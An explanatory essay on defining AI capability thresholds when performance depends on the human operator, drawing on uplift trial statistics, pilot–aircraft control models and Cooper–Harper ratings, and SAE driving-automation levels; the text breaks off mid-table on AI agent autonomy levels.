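# Defining AI capability thresholds when results depend on the human operator

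## What a capability threshold measures, and where the operator enters

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that, when an AI system reaches it, requires its developer or a government to act. Usually the duty is to put stronger protections around the model before anyone outside the company can use it, and sometimes to stop work altogether. AI companies began publishing such thresholds in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve had a written safety policy for their most advanced models. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, compared the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine.

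Under such a rule, if a model has a given capability, the developer must meet a given requirement before proceeding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these rules if-then commitments. OpenAI's policy has two levels. A model that reaches "High" may not go to users until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy described a threshold as a signal that risk had risen meaningfully under the existing safeguards and that the safeguards needed an upgrade. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes that definition, found a quantitative definition for only one of Anthropic's thresholds.

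Governments have since taken up the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

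Risk combines the likelihood of an event with its severity. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that comprehensive risk models are extremely difficult to develop, so developers commonly use model capability as a proxy. In many of the harms that these policies cover, a person does the damage with the model's help, so the quality of the proxy depends on how well it accounts for that person.

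### Model, person, organisation

OpenAI's definition of a capability threshold covers both what a system might help someone do and what it might do by itself, and the two require different tests.

Some thresholds concern a model working alone. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber attacks, for example, covers a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human intervention. The natural check for such a threshold is a model-alone test, in which no person helps the model once the task begins. People still shape the result beforehand through elicitation (the prompting, tools and training that bring out a model's best performance) and the harness (the software that feeds the model its tasks).

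Other thresholds concern a person using the model. They typically specify a kind of operator, meaning the person or team who directs the system, judges its output and acts on it. One example is a novice who knows some basic science and wants to make a known weapon. Testing the model alone gives only indirect evidence about such a threshold, because the novice still has to ask the right question, notice when the answer is wrong and carry out the work.

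A developer can also define a threshold by a model's effect on an organisation. For its High level of AI self-improvement, OpenAI compares the model's effect with that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable engineer as an assistant. Assessing this requires observing the work of a whole laboratory, which depends on the model, how managers divide tasks and how much computing power the staff have.

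Military testers ordinarily treat the person and the machine as one unit, a human-machine system. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a chapter of a report on testing AI for the US Air Force, proposes evaluating such a system by how well the human team performs its tasks. It says the combination might outperform the human alone, the AI alone, or its own previous version. A pair can beat the human alone and still do worse than the AI alone, so anyone claiming that the system "works" needs to say what it was compared with.

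### Success as a function of four things

For a given task, S(m, h, e, t) is the chance that operator h succeeds with model m, tools e and time t.

The operator h brings at least two skills, one in the subject and one in using AI. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running studies of how AI access changes human performance. One expected little benefit for a complete newcomer to generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Those six months would change h but not m.

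The tools, e, include a search engine, laboratory equipment and any harness. The model's effect also depends on how much time the operator has. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), experts in the relevant field are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than entirely new competence. If such an expert has a year, they may succeed with or without the model, so S hardly changes, but if they have only a week, the same model may determine whether they succeed.

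A model-alone test estimates S(m, none, e, t). When the operator is an organisation, h is its whole staff, and rate of output is often a better measure than chance of success.

Uplift is the change in a person's performance caused by access to an AI system, against a baseline, which is what the same kind of person achieves without it. With e and t the same on both sides, it can be a difference:

S(m, h) − S(none, h)

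or a ratio:

S(m, h) / S(none, h)

"None" removes only the model under test. The person keeps everything else in e, which might be a library, a search engine or last year's chatbot. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, defines material uplift as the increase over what an adversary could achieve with other publicly available research or tools. This definition is sensible for measuring the effect of one release. But as free AI models improve, the baseline rises, and a new model can show little uplift even when its users can do far more damage than anyone could a few years earlier. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

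The term "uplift" is used inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the UK AI Safety Institute reserved "uplift studies" for research on bad actors, while OpenAI has used "uplift" for the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next, which involves no human operator. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer because the change can also be zero or negative, and some studies find no improvement from AI access.

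### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model raises the chance of success at some harmful task from 2% to 10% for novices and from 60% to 80% for experts, and that 10,000 novices and 100 experts each try once.

| | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio | People trying | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2% | 10% | 8 points | 5 | 10,000 | 800 |
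| Experts | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 1.33 | 100 | 20 |

By ratio the novices gain more, 5 against 1.33. In percentage points the experts gain more, 20 against 8. Both statements are correct.

Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline. Nobody can succeed more than 100% of the time, so experts who start at 60% can never show a ratio above 1.67, however good the model becomes, while novices who start at 2% can reach 50. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for people who review medical trials, gives the general rule that the ratio cannot exceed one divided by the rate in the comparison group. When that rate is zero, as it is for tasks that no unaided novice completes, the ratio cannot be calculated.

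The comparison also depends on whether we count successes or failures. If we count failures, the experts' rate halves, from 40% to 20%, while the novices' rate falls only from 98% to 90%, so the experts improve more by ratio as well as by difference. The same problem occurs in medical statistics. *Rank reversal in indirect comparisons* (Norton, Miller and colleagues, 2012) showed that three common measures, including the ratio and the difference, can rank the same treatments very differently.

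Multiplying each difference by the number of people trying gives 800 added successes among novices and 20 among experts, although each expert gained more in percentage points. Novices would therefore add more total harm unless an expert's success did at least forty times the damage of a novice's, which may be plausible for some weapons. If the model also led another 10,000 novices to try, novice successes would rise from 200 to 2,000, an increase of 1,800.

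Researchers who model cyber risk do this multiplication explicitly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the volume of attacks by their chance of success and the harm from each, and sorts attackers into five tiers, from low-skilled people who attack in bulk up to nation states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the number of actors, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack. Across its nine scenarios, neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently gained more from AI. This result does not support a rule that one kind of operator is always the main concern, but it is weak evidence because the uplift figures are model estimates, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

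With the invented model, only the novices' result meets a threshold of a fivefold rise in success, and only the experts' result meets a threshold of a 15-point rise. The experts also meet a threshold of succeeding more than half the time, but they already did so without the model. The question of how capable this model is has no single answer until someone specifies the operator, the baseline and the statistic.

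A developer could test only the best operators available and report their 80% success rate, which is useful as a rough ceiling on what anyone can do with the model. But these operators succeed 60% of the time without the model, and the figure leaves out novices, who produce most of the extra successes. Real thresholds often leave such choices open. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, many refer only vaguely to making people more capable or to taking over an expert's job, and don't make clear whether the human in the comparison has AI help.

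### How a trial estimates uplift

The same person can't attempt a task for the first time both with and without the model, so researchers compare groups. If participants chose their own group, the keenest or most skilled might pick the model, and the comparison would mix up their talent with the model's effect. A randomised controlled trial assigns people by chance to a treatment group, which gets the model, or a control group, which doesn't. In large enough groups, the differences in talent tend to even out, and the remaining gap in results is an estimate of the uplift.

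The control group's result is the reference point within a trial, but a policy may need a different one. Paskov and colleagues therefore use "control condition" for the comparison group inside a study and "baseline" for the reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. For example, a control group that had only a search engine in 2024 may be a poor guide to what people can do in 2026 without a particular new model.

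Chance also affects every estimate. Suppose that 200 of the invented novices join a trial, 100 with the model and 100 without, and that the results match the true rates, with 10 successes against 2. The estimated difference is 8 points. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 14.5 points for the difference and 1.1 to 22 for the ratio. If the trial were repeated many times, about 95 of every 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. People often misread this as a 95% chance that the true value lies in this particular interval.

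On this evidence, the model might barely help or might multiply success twentyfold, so nobody could tell whether it had crossed a fivefold threshold. With 1,000 people in each group, the ratio's range would narrow to between 3.1 and 8, which still does not settle the question. Trials that large are rare. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, only three had more than 1,000 participants, and the median was 110.

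By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when a 95% interval excludes "no effect", which is 0 for a difference and 1 for a ratio. With 50 novices in each group and the same success rates, the interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 17 points. Researchers could then truthfully report no significant effect even if the model actually multiplies novices' success by five. The textbook appendix *Fundamental Statistics* advises doctors to examine both ends of an interval and ask whether each would matter in practice. This check is also useful for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

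The cases below, which range from test pilots to AI researchers, provide real data on how much the operator changes the result. They also test whether a developer can still measure a threshold in time to act when its definition specifies the operator, baseline and statistic.

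## Pilot and aircraft: rating a machine by how it behaves in human hands

In December 1907 the US Army Signal Corps published a specification for a flying machine. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, quote its requirement that the machine steer "in all directions without difficulty". Whether a machine steers without difficulty depends on who is steering, and the Army accounted for this in another clause, which required that an intelligent man be able to become proficient with the machine in a reasonable time.

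Such a requirement was hard to check. In 1930 two British researchers concluded that mathematics could hardly help, because pilots adapt. A pilot who had found the best way to handle one aircraft would change his methods on the next, perhaps without noticing. Measurements of a pilot in one aircraft therefore didn't apply to another, and measurements of the aircraft alone left out the pilot's effect. The engineers who made progress studied pilot and aircraft together.

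### Feedback and requisite variety

In a feedback loop, the result of an action returns to the actor and changes the next action. A pilot trying to hold the nose level sees it drop, pulls back on the stick, sees how far the nose has risen, and then eases off or pulls harder. This loop closes within a second or two, but others are slow, such as the one in which AI tools speed up work on the next AI model. The mathematician Norbert Wiener put feedback loops at the centre of *Cybernetics* (1948), which treated control in animals and machines with the same concepts. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) traces the present debate about human control of AI systems partly to Wiener.

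Engineers were using the idea before Wiener's book came out. During the Second World War Arnold Tustin, a British electrical engineer, studied gunners who aimed a power-driven gun by hand. He hoped the relation between their movements and the aiming error would be simple enough for the existing theory of automatic control to also describe the gunner.

Under the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a controller can correct only as many kinds of disturbance as it can tell apart and answer. Suppose twelve kinds of gust can hit an aircraft and, under any one response, each tips it into a different position. If the pilot knows only one response, the aircraft can end up in any of twelve positions. With four responses, he can at best limit it to three, and he needs twelve to keep it in one. Even twelve responses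 are not enough if he can't tell the gusts apart. If his instruments show only six different readings, at least two gusts share a reading, so he answers both in the same way and they leave the aircraft in different positions.

Ashby's law leaves out timing. A pilot may choose the right response and still make matters worse by giving it half a second late.

### The crossover model, step by step

McRuer, an engineer, and Krendel, a professor of operations research, included timing in their account of the loop. In the basic experiment, a subject watches a screen that shows only the error, the gap between where a simulated vehicle is and where it should be. A random-looking signal keeps moving the target, and the subject uses a small stick to try to hold the error at zero. The experimenters then change how the vehicle responds to the stick and compare the recordings of the error and the stick's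 movements.

Three such rules are K, K/s and K/s², where K is a constant, s stands for rate of change and 1/s stands for integration, or accumulation over time. Under K, the stick sets the vehicle's position. Under K/s, it sets how fast the position changes, roughly as a steering wheel sets how fast a car's heading turns. Under K/s², it sets the acceleration, as in a spacecraft that keeps rotating until the pilot stops it with an opposite push.

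| Machine | What the stick sets | What the operator does with the error | Operator's form | Operator × machine | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | Position | Accumulates it over time | 1/s | 1/s | 0.18 s |
| K/s | Rate | Responds in proportion to it | constant | 1/s | 0.14 s |
| K/s² | Acceleration | Responds to how fast it is changing | s | 1/s | 0.43 s |

In each row the operator makes up for what the machine lacks, and the product of operator and machine has the same form, a constant divided by s, with a delay. A professional instructor pilot produced the results for K/s and K/s². The K result came from a relatively untrained non-pilot, so its delay isn't comparable with the other two delays.

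To see how the loop treats fast and slow movements, engineers replace s with jω, where ω is frequency in radians per second (one full cycle is about 6.3 radians) and j is the square root of −1. This gives the crossover model:

Y_p(jω) · Y_c(jω) ≈ ω_c · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Y_p stands for the pilot and Y_c for the aircraft. Dividing by jω halves the size of the loop's response each time the frequency of the movement doubles, and makes the response lag by a quarter of a cycle, or 90°. The factor e^(−jωτ) is a pure delay of τ seconds, which adds lag without changing the size of the response. At the crossover frequency, ω_c, the response is as large as the error that drives it. The loop corrects most of the error in movements much slower than this and does little about much faster ones.

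For the K/s² machine, the pilot's part is K_p · jω · e^(−jωτ), where K_p measures how strongly the pilot reacts. Multiplying by K/(jω)² cancels one jω and leaves K_p · K · e^(−jωτ)/(jω), so ω_c is K_p times K. If an engineer makes the stick twice as sensitive, a practised pilot reacts half as strongly and ω_c stays the same.

The approximation holds only near the crossover frequency. In this simple form, it covers only one controlled variable at a time, and only inputs the pilot can't predict, because a pilot who recognises a pattern can act before the error appears. It also leaves out the part of the stick movement that isn't linearly related to the error, which McRuer and Krendel call the remnant.

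The subjects were well-trained, highly motivated men who gave one task their full attention, and McRuer and Krendel regard the resulting values as about the best that pilots can produce. In ordinary flight, the crossover frequency is lower and the delay longer. A subject's crossover frequency also rises with practice until it levels off. These figures therefore represent an upper limit on pilot performance, much like the result a developer gets by testing an AI model only with its best operators.

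### What similar output hides

In a specific task, a pilot can reach essentially the same performance with a wide range of aircraft by making up for what the aircraft lacks, but this leaves the pilot less capacity for other duties and for planning ahead. *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (Cooper and Harper, 1969) gives this as one of three reasons for not relying on measured performance. A test that records only the flight path can miss the lost capacity.

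The pilot also responds more slowly with a K/s² machine than with a K/s machine, because anticipating where the error is heading takes longer than reacting to its size. In one set of measurements that McRuer and Krendel report, the crossover frequency ω_c was 4.75 rad/s with a delay of 0.18 s for a K/s machine, and 3.25 rad/s with a delay of 0.33 s for a K/s² machine. When the target moves slowly, the typical error is roughly proportional to 1/ω_c, so it should be nearly one and a half times as large on the K/s² machine.

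A longer delay also brings the loop closer to instability. Feedback works because each correction opposes the error. If a correction arrives half a cycle late, or 180°, the error has changed sign in the meantime and the correction adds to it. At the crossover frequency such a correction comes back at full strength, and the oscillation never dies out. The integration in the loop always takes up 90° of the available 180°. The delay takes up another ω_c · τ radians, and the remainder is the phase margin:

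phase margin = 90° − ω_c · τ (with ω_c · τ converted to degrees, at 57.3° per radian)

At 3 rad/s, a delay of 0.3 s uses up about 52° and leaves a margin of 38°, so the loop settles. A delay of 0.5 s leaves only about 4°, so the loop barely settles, and at 0.52 s no margin remains. By the same formula, the margin in the measurements above is about 41° for the K/s machine and 29° for the K/s² machine. Both pilots keep the error under control, but the pilot of the K/s² machine has less margin for unexpected changes.

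### The landing of *Enterprise*

On 26 October 1977 the astronauts Fred Haise and Gordon Fullerton glided the Space Shuttle *Enterprise*, an unpowered test orbiter, towards the concrete runway at Edwards Air Force Base in California. They had landed it twice before, on the dry lake bed nearby. This time Haise was trying to touch down at a chosen spot. Close to the ground, his corrections fell out of sync with the orbiter's motion. It pitched up and down, touched the runway, bounced and rocked from side to side. The motion died down when he relaxed his control, and the orbiter landed safely.

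Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation. It stops when the pilot lets go of the controls, but the name is a little unfair to pilots because the oscillation also depends on the aircraft. Later analysis pointed to delays in the orbiter's flight control system and to limits on how fast its control surfaces could move.

The crossover model roughly explains why the exact landing spot mattered. A pilot who wants more precision corrects harder, which raises ω_c. With a delay of 0.5 s (an illustrative figure, not one measured on *Enterprise*), raising ω_c from 2 to 3 rad/s cuts the phase margin from 33° to 4°. The explanation is only approximate because the formula assumes that the controls respond in proportion to the pilot's input, which stops being true when a control surface is already moving as fast as it can.

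Cooper and Harper had published a six-point classification of this tendency eight years earlier, separate from their main scale. In its two worst grades, the pilot has to release the stick or hold it still.

Haise was a highly trained pilot who had already landed this orbiter twice, though with a streamlined tail cone attached. Those landings were weak evidence about how a more difficult one would go. Test engineers try to avoid being misled like this by choosing demanding tasks. The Society of Flight Test Engineers' *Handling Qualities* requires, among other things, repeatable tasks with control inputs frequent enough to stress the system.

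### The Cooper–Harper scale

Test pilots had been rating aircraft numerically for years before 1969, but each research group tended to make up its own scale. Cooper's original scale ran from 1 to 10 and used the adjective "Unprintable" for an aircraft whose motions might be violent enough to prevent the pilot's escape. It also mixed normal flight with emergencies, so pilots interpreted it in different ways. In the 1969 revision, pilots answer three questions to reach a rating.

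An uncontrollable aircraft gets a rating of 10. If the aircraft is controllable but the pilot cannot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload, the rating is 7, 8 or 9. If the pilot can achieve that but the aircraft still needs improvement, the rating is 4, 5 or 6. An aircraft that is satisfactory without improvement gets 1, 2 or 3. Within each group, the pilot picks the number whose description fits best.

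Those descriptions depend on what Cooper and Harper call compensation, the extra effort and attention a pilot needs to maintain a given performance despite the aircraft's deficiencies. At a rating of 4, the pilot achieves the desired performance with moderate compensation. At 5, the pilot can reach only a lower, "adequate" standard, with considerable compensation, and at 6 the same standard takes extensive compensation. At 7, the pilot cannot achieve adequate performance even with the most effort they can tolerate, though control is not in doubt. At 9, the pilot needs intense effort just to keep control.

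The US military's specification for flying qualities, MIL-F-8785B, also dates from 1969 and uses three levels. By the usual correspondence, the boundaries between them fall at ratings of 3½ and 6½:

| Pilot's verdict | Rating | Flying-qualities level |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory without improvement | 1–3 | Level 1: clearly adequate for this phase of flight |
| Adequate performance at a tolerable workload, but improvement warranted | 4–6 | Level 2: adequate, with more workload or a less effective mission |
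| Controllable, but adequate performance out of reach at a tolerable workload | 7–9 | Level 3: safe to control, but with excessive workload or an inadequate mission |
| Not controllable | 10 | Outside the levels |

These levels grade how well a pilot can do a job with a given aircraft, whereas the levels of driving automation divide the driving between driver and car.

The specification also limits how often failures may drop an aircraft to a lower level. Within the normal range of operation, they may reduce it to Level 2 on fewer than one flight in 100, and to Level 3 on fewer than one in 10,000. This fits with Cooper and Harper's advice that the pilot should rate a lasting failure as if it persisted for the whole task, and leave its probability to someone else. Otherwise, a pilot who knows that a failure is rare might rate it more leniently, and readers couldn't tell how much the failure's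 probability had affected the handling rating.

### What a rating holds constant

A Cooper–Harper rating applies to an aircraft in a specific task, such as a landing approach, not to the aircraft in general. Before the flight, the engineers and the pilot agree on what the pilot must accomplish and under what conditions, including weather, visibility, instruments and any failures. They also need a standard of performance, which for a landing could specify the vertical speed at touchdown and the distance from the intended spot. Changing the standard may change the rating, even with the same pilot and aircraft.

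The pilot is the hardest part to hold constant. Cooper and Harper generally want each pilot to judge the aircraft in terms of his own skill and training. To find the effect of skill, engineers compare ratings from pilots with different but representative levels of experience. An earlier draft of the scale mentioned skill in the descriptions of ratings 8 and 9, but Cooper and Harper described workload there instead and left skill to be addressed in the design of the whole test programme.

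They allow an exception when a research pilot has to judge how an aircraft would suit the least skilled pilots in an operational group. That may be unavoidable if no such pilots can safely take part, but the rating then depends on the difficulties an expert imagines those pilots would have.

Training doesn't remove every difference between pilots. Rotor & Wing's *Flight-Test Icon Takes Last Flight* notes that pilots unconsciously judge an aircraft against others they have flown, and presents the scale as a way to make their opinions comparable. Uplift has a similar baseline problem, but here the baseline is in the pilot's memory. Cooper and Harper tried to avoid it by tying each rating to the demands of the task instead of to the last aircraft flown. When pilots disagree widely, Cooper and Harper usually blame incomplete preparation of the test.

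The rating scale is ordinal, so a 6 is worse than a 4, but nobody has shown that the step from 4 to 5 equals the step from 5 to 6. Averaging ratings is therefore risky. If one pilot gives a 2 and another an 8, the average of 5 reflects neither pilot's assessment of the aircraft. Cooper and Harper also insist on recording the pilots' comments, because a designer can't tell from a rating alone what to fix.

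In one evaluation of landing approaches, an airline pilot rated some aircraft 5 and 6, which on the scale means they have deficiencies but are usable. He later remarked that his airline would not accept anything worse than 4½. Cooper and Harper see no contradiction, because he had rated the handling and the 4½ limit was his airline's decision about what to buy. Another buyer could set a different limit from the same ratings without repeating the flights.

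AI developers could keep these two decisions apart in the same way. One group would report what specified operators achieved with a model and how much time and effort it took, and another would set the threshold. Often one company does both, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a model stayed below a threshold because of its measured performance or because of where the company set the threshold.

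### How far the comparison with AI goes

A skilled user can hide differences between AI models, much as a skilled pilot can hide differences between aircraft. Suppose an experienced programmer produces the same working program with a good AI model and with a mediocre one, but spends an extra day finding the mediocre model's mistakes. The models look equal if the test records only whether the program works. The same test would show a difference with a novice who can't find the mistakes. Recording time and effort as well as success would show it even with experts.

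AI evaluations and aircraft handling tests also need to specify similar things. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines a system's context of use as the characteristics of its users, what they do, how people and machines share the work, the situations that can arise and the wider setting. A Cooper–Harper test specifies nearly all of these before the flight.

Test pilots are a small, trained population, while the operators in AI thresholds range from people with little scientific training to expert teams working for a state. When a research pilot imagines the least skilled operational pilot, he imagines someone qualified who shares some of his training. An expert biologist imagining what a novice would do with a chatbot has much less in common with that novice. A rating from a few experts may be good enough for an aircraft that only qualified people will fly, but for AI it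 is a poor substitute for testing the novices themselves.

The feedback also differs. In McRuer and Krendel's experiments, the subject sees the error continuously, but someone following an AI model's laboratory instructions may not learn of a mistake until the experiment fails days later, and even then may not know which step was wrong. Ashby's law applies here because a user who can't tell a sound answer from a plausible wrong one can't respond differently to the two, however many tools are available. A better model helps such a user by making fewer mistakes or by pointing them out, but a test with experts would show little of either benefit.

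Many people who use AI agents do something closer to what the National Academies call supervisory control. The operator sets the goals, monitors whether the work is going as planned, and steps in when it isn't. This kind of work has no obvious equivalent of ω_c or phase margin. Delay surely matters, since an agent can do a great deal between checks, but the formula for a pilot's stick is unlikely to give the right number.

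Aircraft tasks are also stable. A landing approach today poses much the same problem as it did in 1969, and a rating can stay useful for as long as the aircraft and its job remain the same. The crossover experiments depend on a vehicle with constant characteristics and an operator who has practised until performance settles. An AI model's answers vary with the phrasing of a request and with what the user has already typed, so the user and the model both adapt at once. Developers may also replace the model before users have finished learning to use it, which leaves no settled performance to measure.

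Finally, a handling-qualities test treats a heavy workload as a defect because everyone wants the pilot to succeed. Under a threshold for dangerous capabilities, a heavy workload offers some protection, because the developer wants the people misusing the model to fail. How much protection is hard to know, since the answer to Cooper and Harper's second question depends on what workload the pilot finds tolerable, and a determined attacker may tolerate far more than any airline would ask of its crew.

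## Driving automation: levels defined by what the human must still do

The manufacturer of a driving automation system sets its level by deciding during design what the system will do and what the person in the car must still do, whereas a Cooper–Harper rating comes from test flights. The usual scale, from 0 to 5, comes from J3016, a document first issued in 2014 by the engineering association SAE International.

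The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026) gives the levels new short descriptions. Level 2 used to be "partial driving automation" and Level 3 "conditional driving automation", and a driver could learn almost nothing from those names. The new description of Level 2 includes continual supervision by the driver, and the one for Level 3 includes the need for a human to drive after an alert or an evident malfunction.

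### The task, the fallback and the conditions

The levels depend on three terms defined in the previous edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and route. The operational design domain is the set of conditions the system can handle, such as slow traffic on a motorway in fair weather. The fallback is the response when the system fails or the car leaves that domain. A person performing the fallback can drive on by hand or bring the car to a stable stop.

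| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | No set limits |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive |

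The system has to do its part on a sustained basis. Ordinary cruise control holds a speed without responding to the car in front, so it doesn't even reach Level 1. Levels apply to individual features, not to the whole car, so the same car might offer Level 2 assistance on the motorway and Level 4 parking.

### Who watches the road

Levels 2 and 3 can look identical from outside the car, since in both the car steers itself with somebody in the driver's seat. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, summarises Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor". At Level 3 the system drives, and the person must be available to take over on request.

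At Level 2, the driver has to notice problems, and the system need not warn of them. At Level 3, the person can stop watching the road but has to stay what SAE International calls "receptive". It compares this to a fire alarm, which people can hear and act on without having monitored it. After asking for help, a Level 3 system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds. Even if no alert sounds, the person must also respond to an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car sideways, but they needn't notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

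The drafters meant this boundary to be sharp. Discussing the popular term "Level 2-Plus", one of them told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), "There are no in-betweens!" Even so, slogans at Chinese car launches included "L2.9 smart driving", according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*.

### A level is assigned, not measured

SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level. The level reflects the manufacturer's design intent, so poor performance by the system or the person doesn't automatically change it. If someone falls asleep while a Level 3 system is driving, their role is still to be ready to take over. A prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even if a test driver supervises it throughout.

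A higher number doesn't mean a better system either. Shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, because nothing can get in their way. Driving at Level 3 on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is far harder. SAE International therefore calls the levels nominal, meaning that the numbers are only names, unlike Cooper–Harper ratings, which rank aircraft.

In the notation S(m, h, e, t), a level fixes what the operator h must do and, through the operating conditions, part of the setting, but it doesn't require a particular value of S. The 2021 edition specifies that the Level 3 user must be qualified and able to drive, which is more than many AI thresholds specify about their operators. It doesn't specify how quickly that user must react or how often they must succeed.

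### Whether people do the job they are given

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 129 studies. Take-over time runs from the alert, or from the critical event if there is no alert, to the moment the driver resumes control. Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within each study, then results across studies, and then combined both comparisons in one statistical model.

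The average across conditions was about 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds. A car at 100 km/h covers roughly 75 metres in 2.7 seconds. The averages for single conditions ranged from 0.7 seconds to nearly 20. Each of these is an average over a group of drivers, so individual drivers must vary more. Conditions with slower averages also had a wider spread, so a designer who allows for the average driver will leave the slowest drivers shortest of time in those conditions.

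Drivers took longer to resume control when they held a phone or other device, or were doing something else that needed their eyes. They were faster in urgent situations, and faster if they had already been through one take-over in the same experiment. The effect of urgency makes the long times harder to interpret, because a driver with twenty seconds to spare may use them all. The effect of practice is more worrying, because experimenters stage take-overs often enough to study them, whereas an owner may go months without one. A driver who grabs the wheel quickly also isn't necessarily making a good decision about where to steer, so I would treat 2.7 seconds as an optimistic figure for ordinary use.

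In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why practice would be a problem. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator watches a process that rarely goes wrong and takes over when it does, which is when the work is hardest. But manual skill fades without use, so the operator faces the hardest situations with little recent practice. The National Academies list a related effect, the automation conundrum, in which people become less likely to know what is going on and to be able to take over as the automation they oversee becomes more reliable.

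In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, uses stop signs as an example. If a car stops at only half of them, its driver will be ready to brake at every one. But if it has stopped at 999 in a row, hardly any driver will be ready to brake when it runs the thousandth.

Some invented numbers show how a better car can lead to a slightly worse human-machine system. Suppose one car fails at half of all stop signs, and its driver catches 99.9% of the failures. The pair then runs 0.5 × 0.001 of all stop signs, or 5 in 10,000. Suppose a second car fails 500 times less often, at 1 in 1,000 stop signs, but its driver has relaxed and catches only 40% of the failures. That pair runs 0.001 × 0.6, or 6 in 10,000. Nobody has shown that real drivers relax by this amount, and if the second driver caught 60% of the failures, the second pair would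 do better. A test of the car alone couldn't show which case applied.

Some crashes fit Bainbridge's account. In October 2025 a Changan car in assisted-driving mode hit a broken-down lorry trailer on an expressway in Jiangxi Province, killing a family of three. The car had failed to detect the trailer, and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. City News Service reports that official investigators named over-reliance and distraction as the primary causes. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian, and Flemisch and colleagues say the operator's complacency was central to the investigation. They had earlier described an "unsafe valley" between Levels 2 and 3, where the car drives well enough for people to stop watching the road while it still needs their supervision.

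Individual crashes show that drivers don't always watch the road, even when the manual makes them responsible for doing so. But we can't tell from these crashes how common inattention is, or whether the same drivers would have crashed without assistance.

### From undersea robots to AI agents

Scales of this kind are older than automated cars. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels for sharing decisions between a person and a computer. At the lowest level, the person does everything up to handing the computer a task to carry out. Further up, the computer offers options, then recommends one, then acts if the person approves. Higher still, it acts unless the person stops it in time. Near the top, it does the whole job and tells the person only if asked, or only if it decides the person should know.

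A single scale does not easily describe a system that automates one part of a job and leaves another entirely to a person. A medical scanner, for instance, might find and measure every suspicious spot but suggest no treatment. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which designers can automate to a different degree. The researchers judged a design first by its effects on people, including workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

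*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence, applies the idea to general-purpose AI. It uses separate scales for performance and autonomy. On the performance scale, a "Competent" system at least matches the median skilled adult, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults. J3016 has no equivalent of this scale. The autonomy scale runs from AI as a tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Better performance makes more autonomy possible, but people can still choose to use an expert-level system as a tool.

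*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is closer to J3016. It defines five levels by the user's role and treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability.

| Role of the user | What the user does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Directs the work and makes the decisions | Helps when asked |
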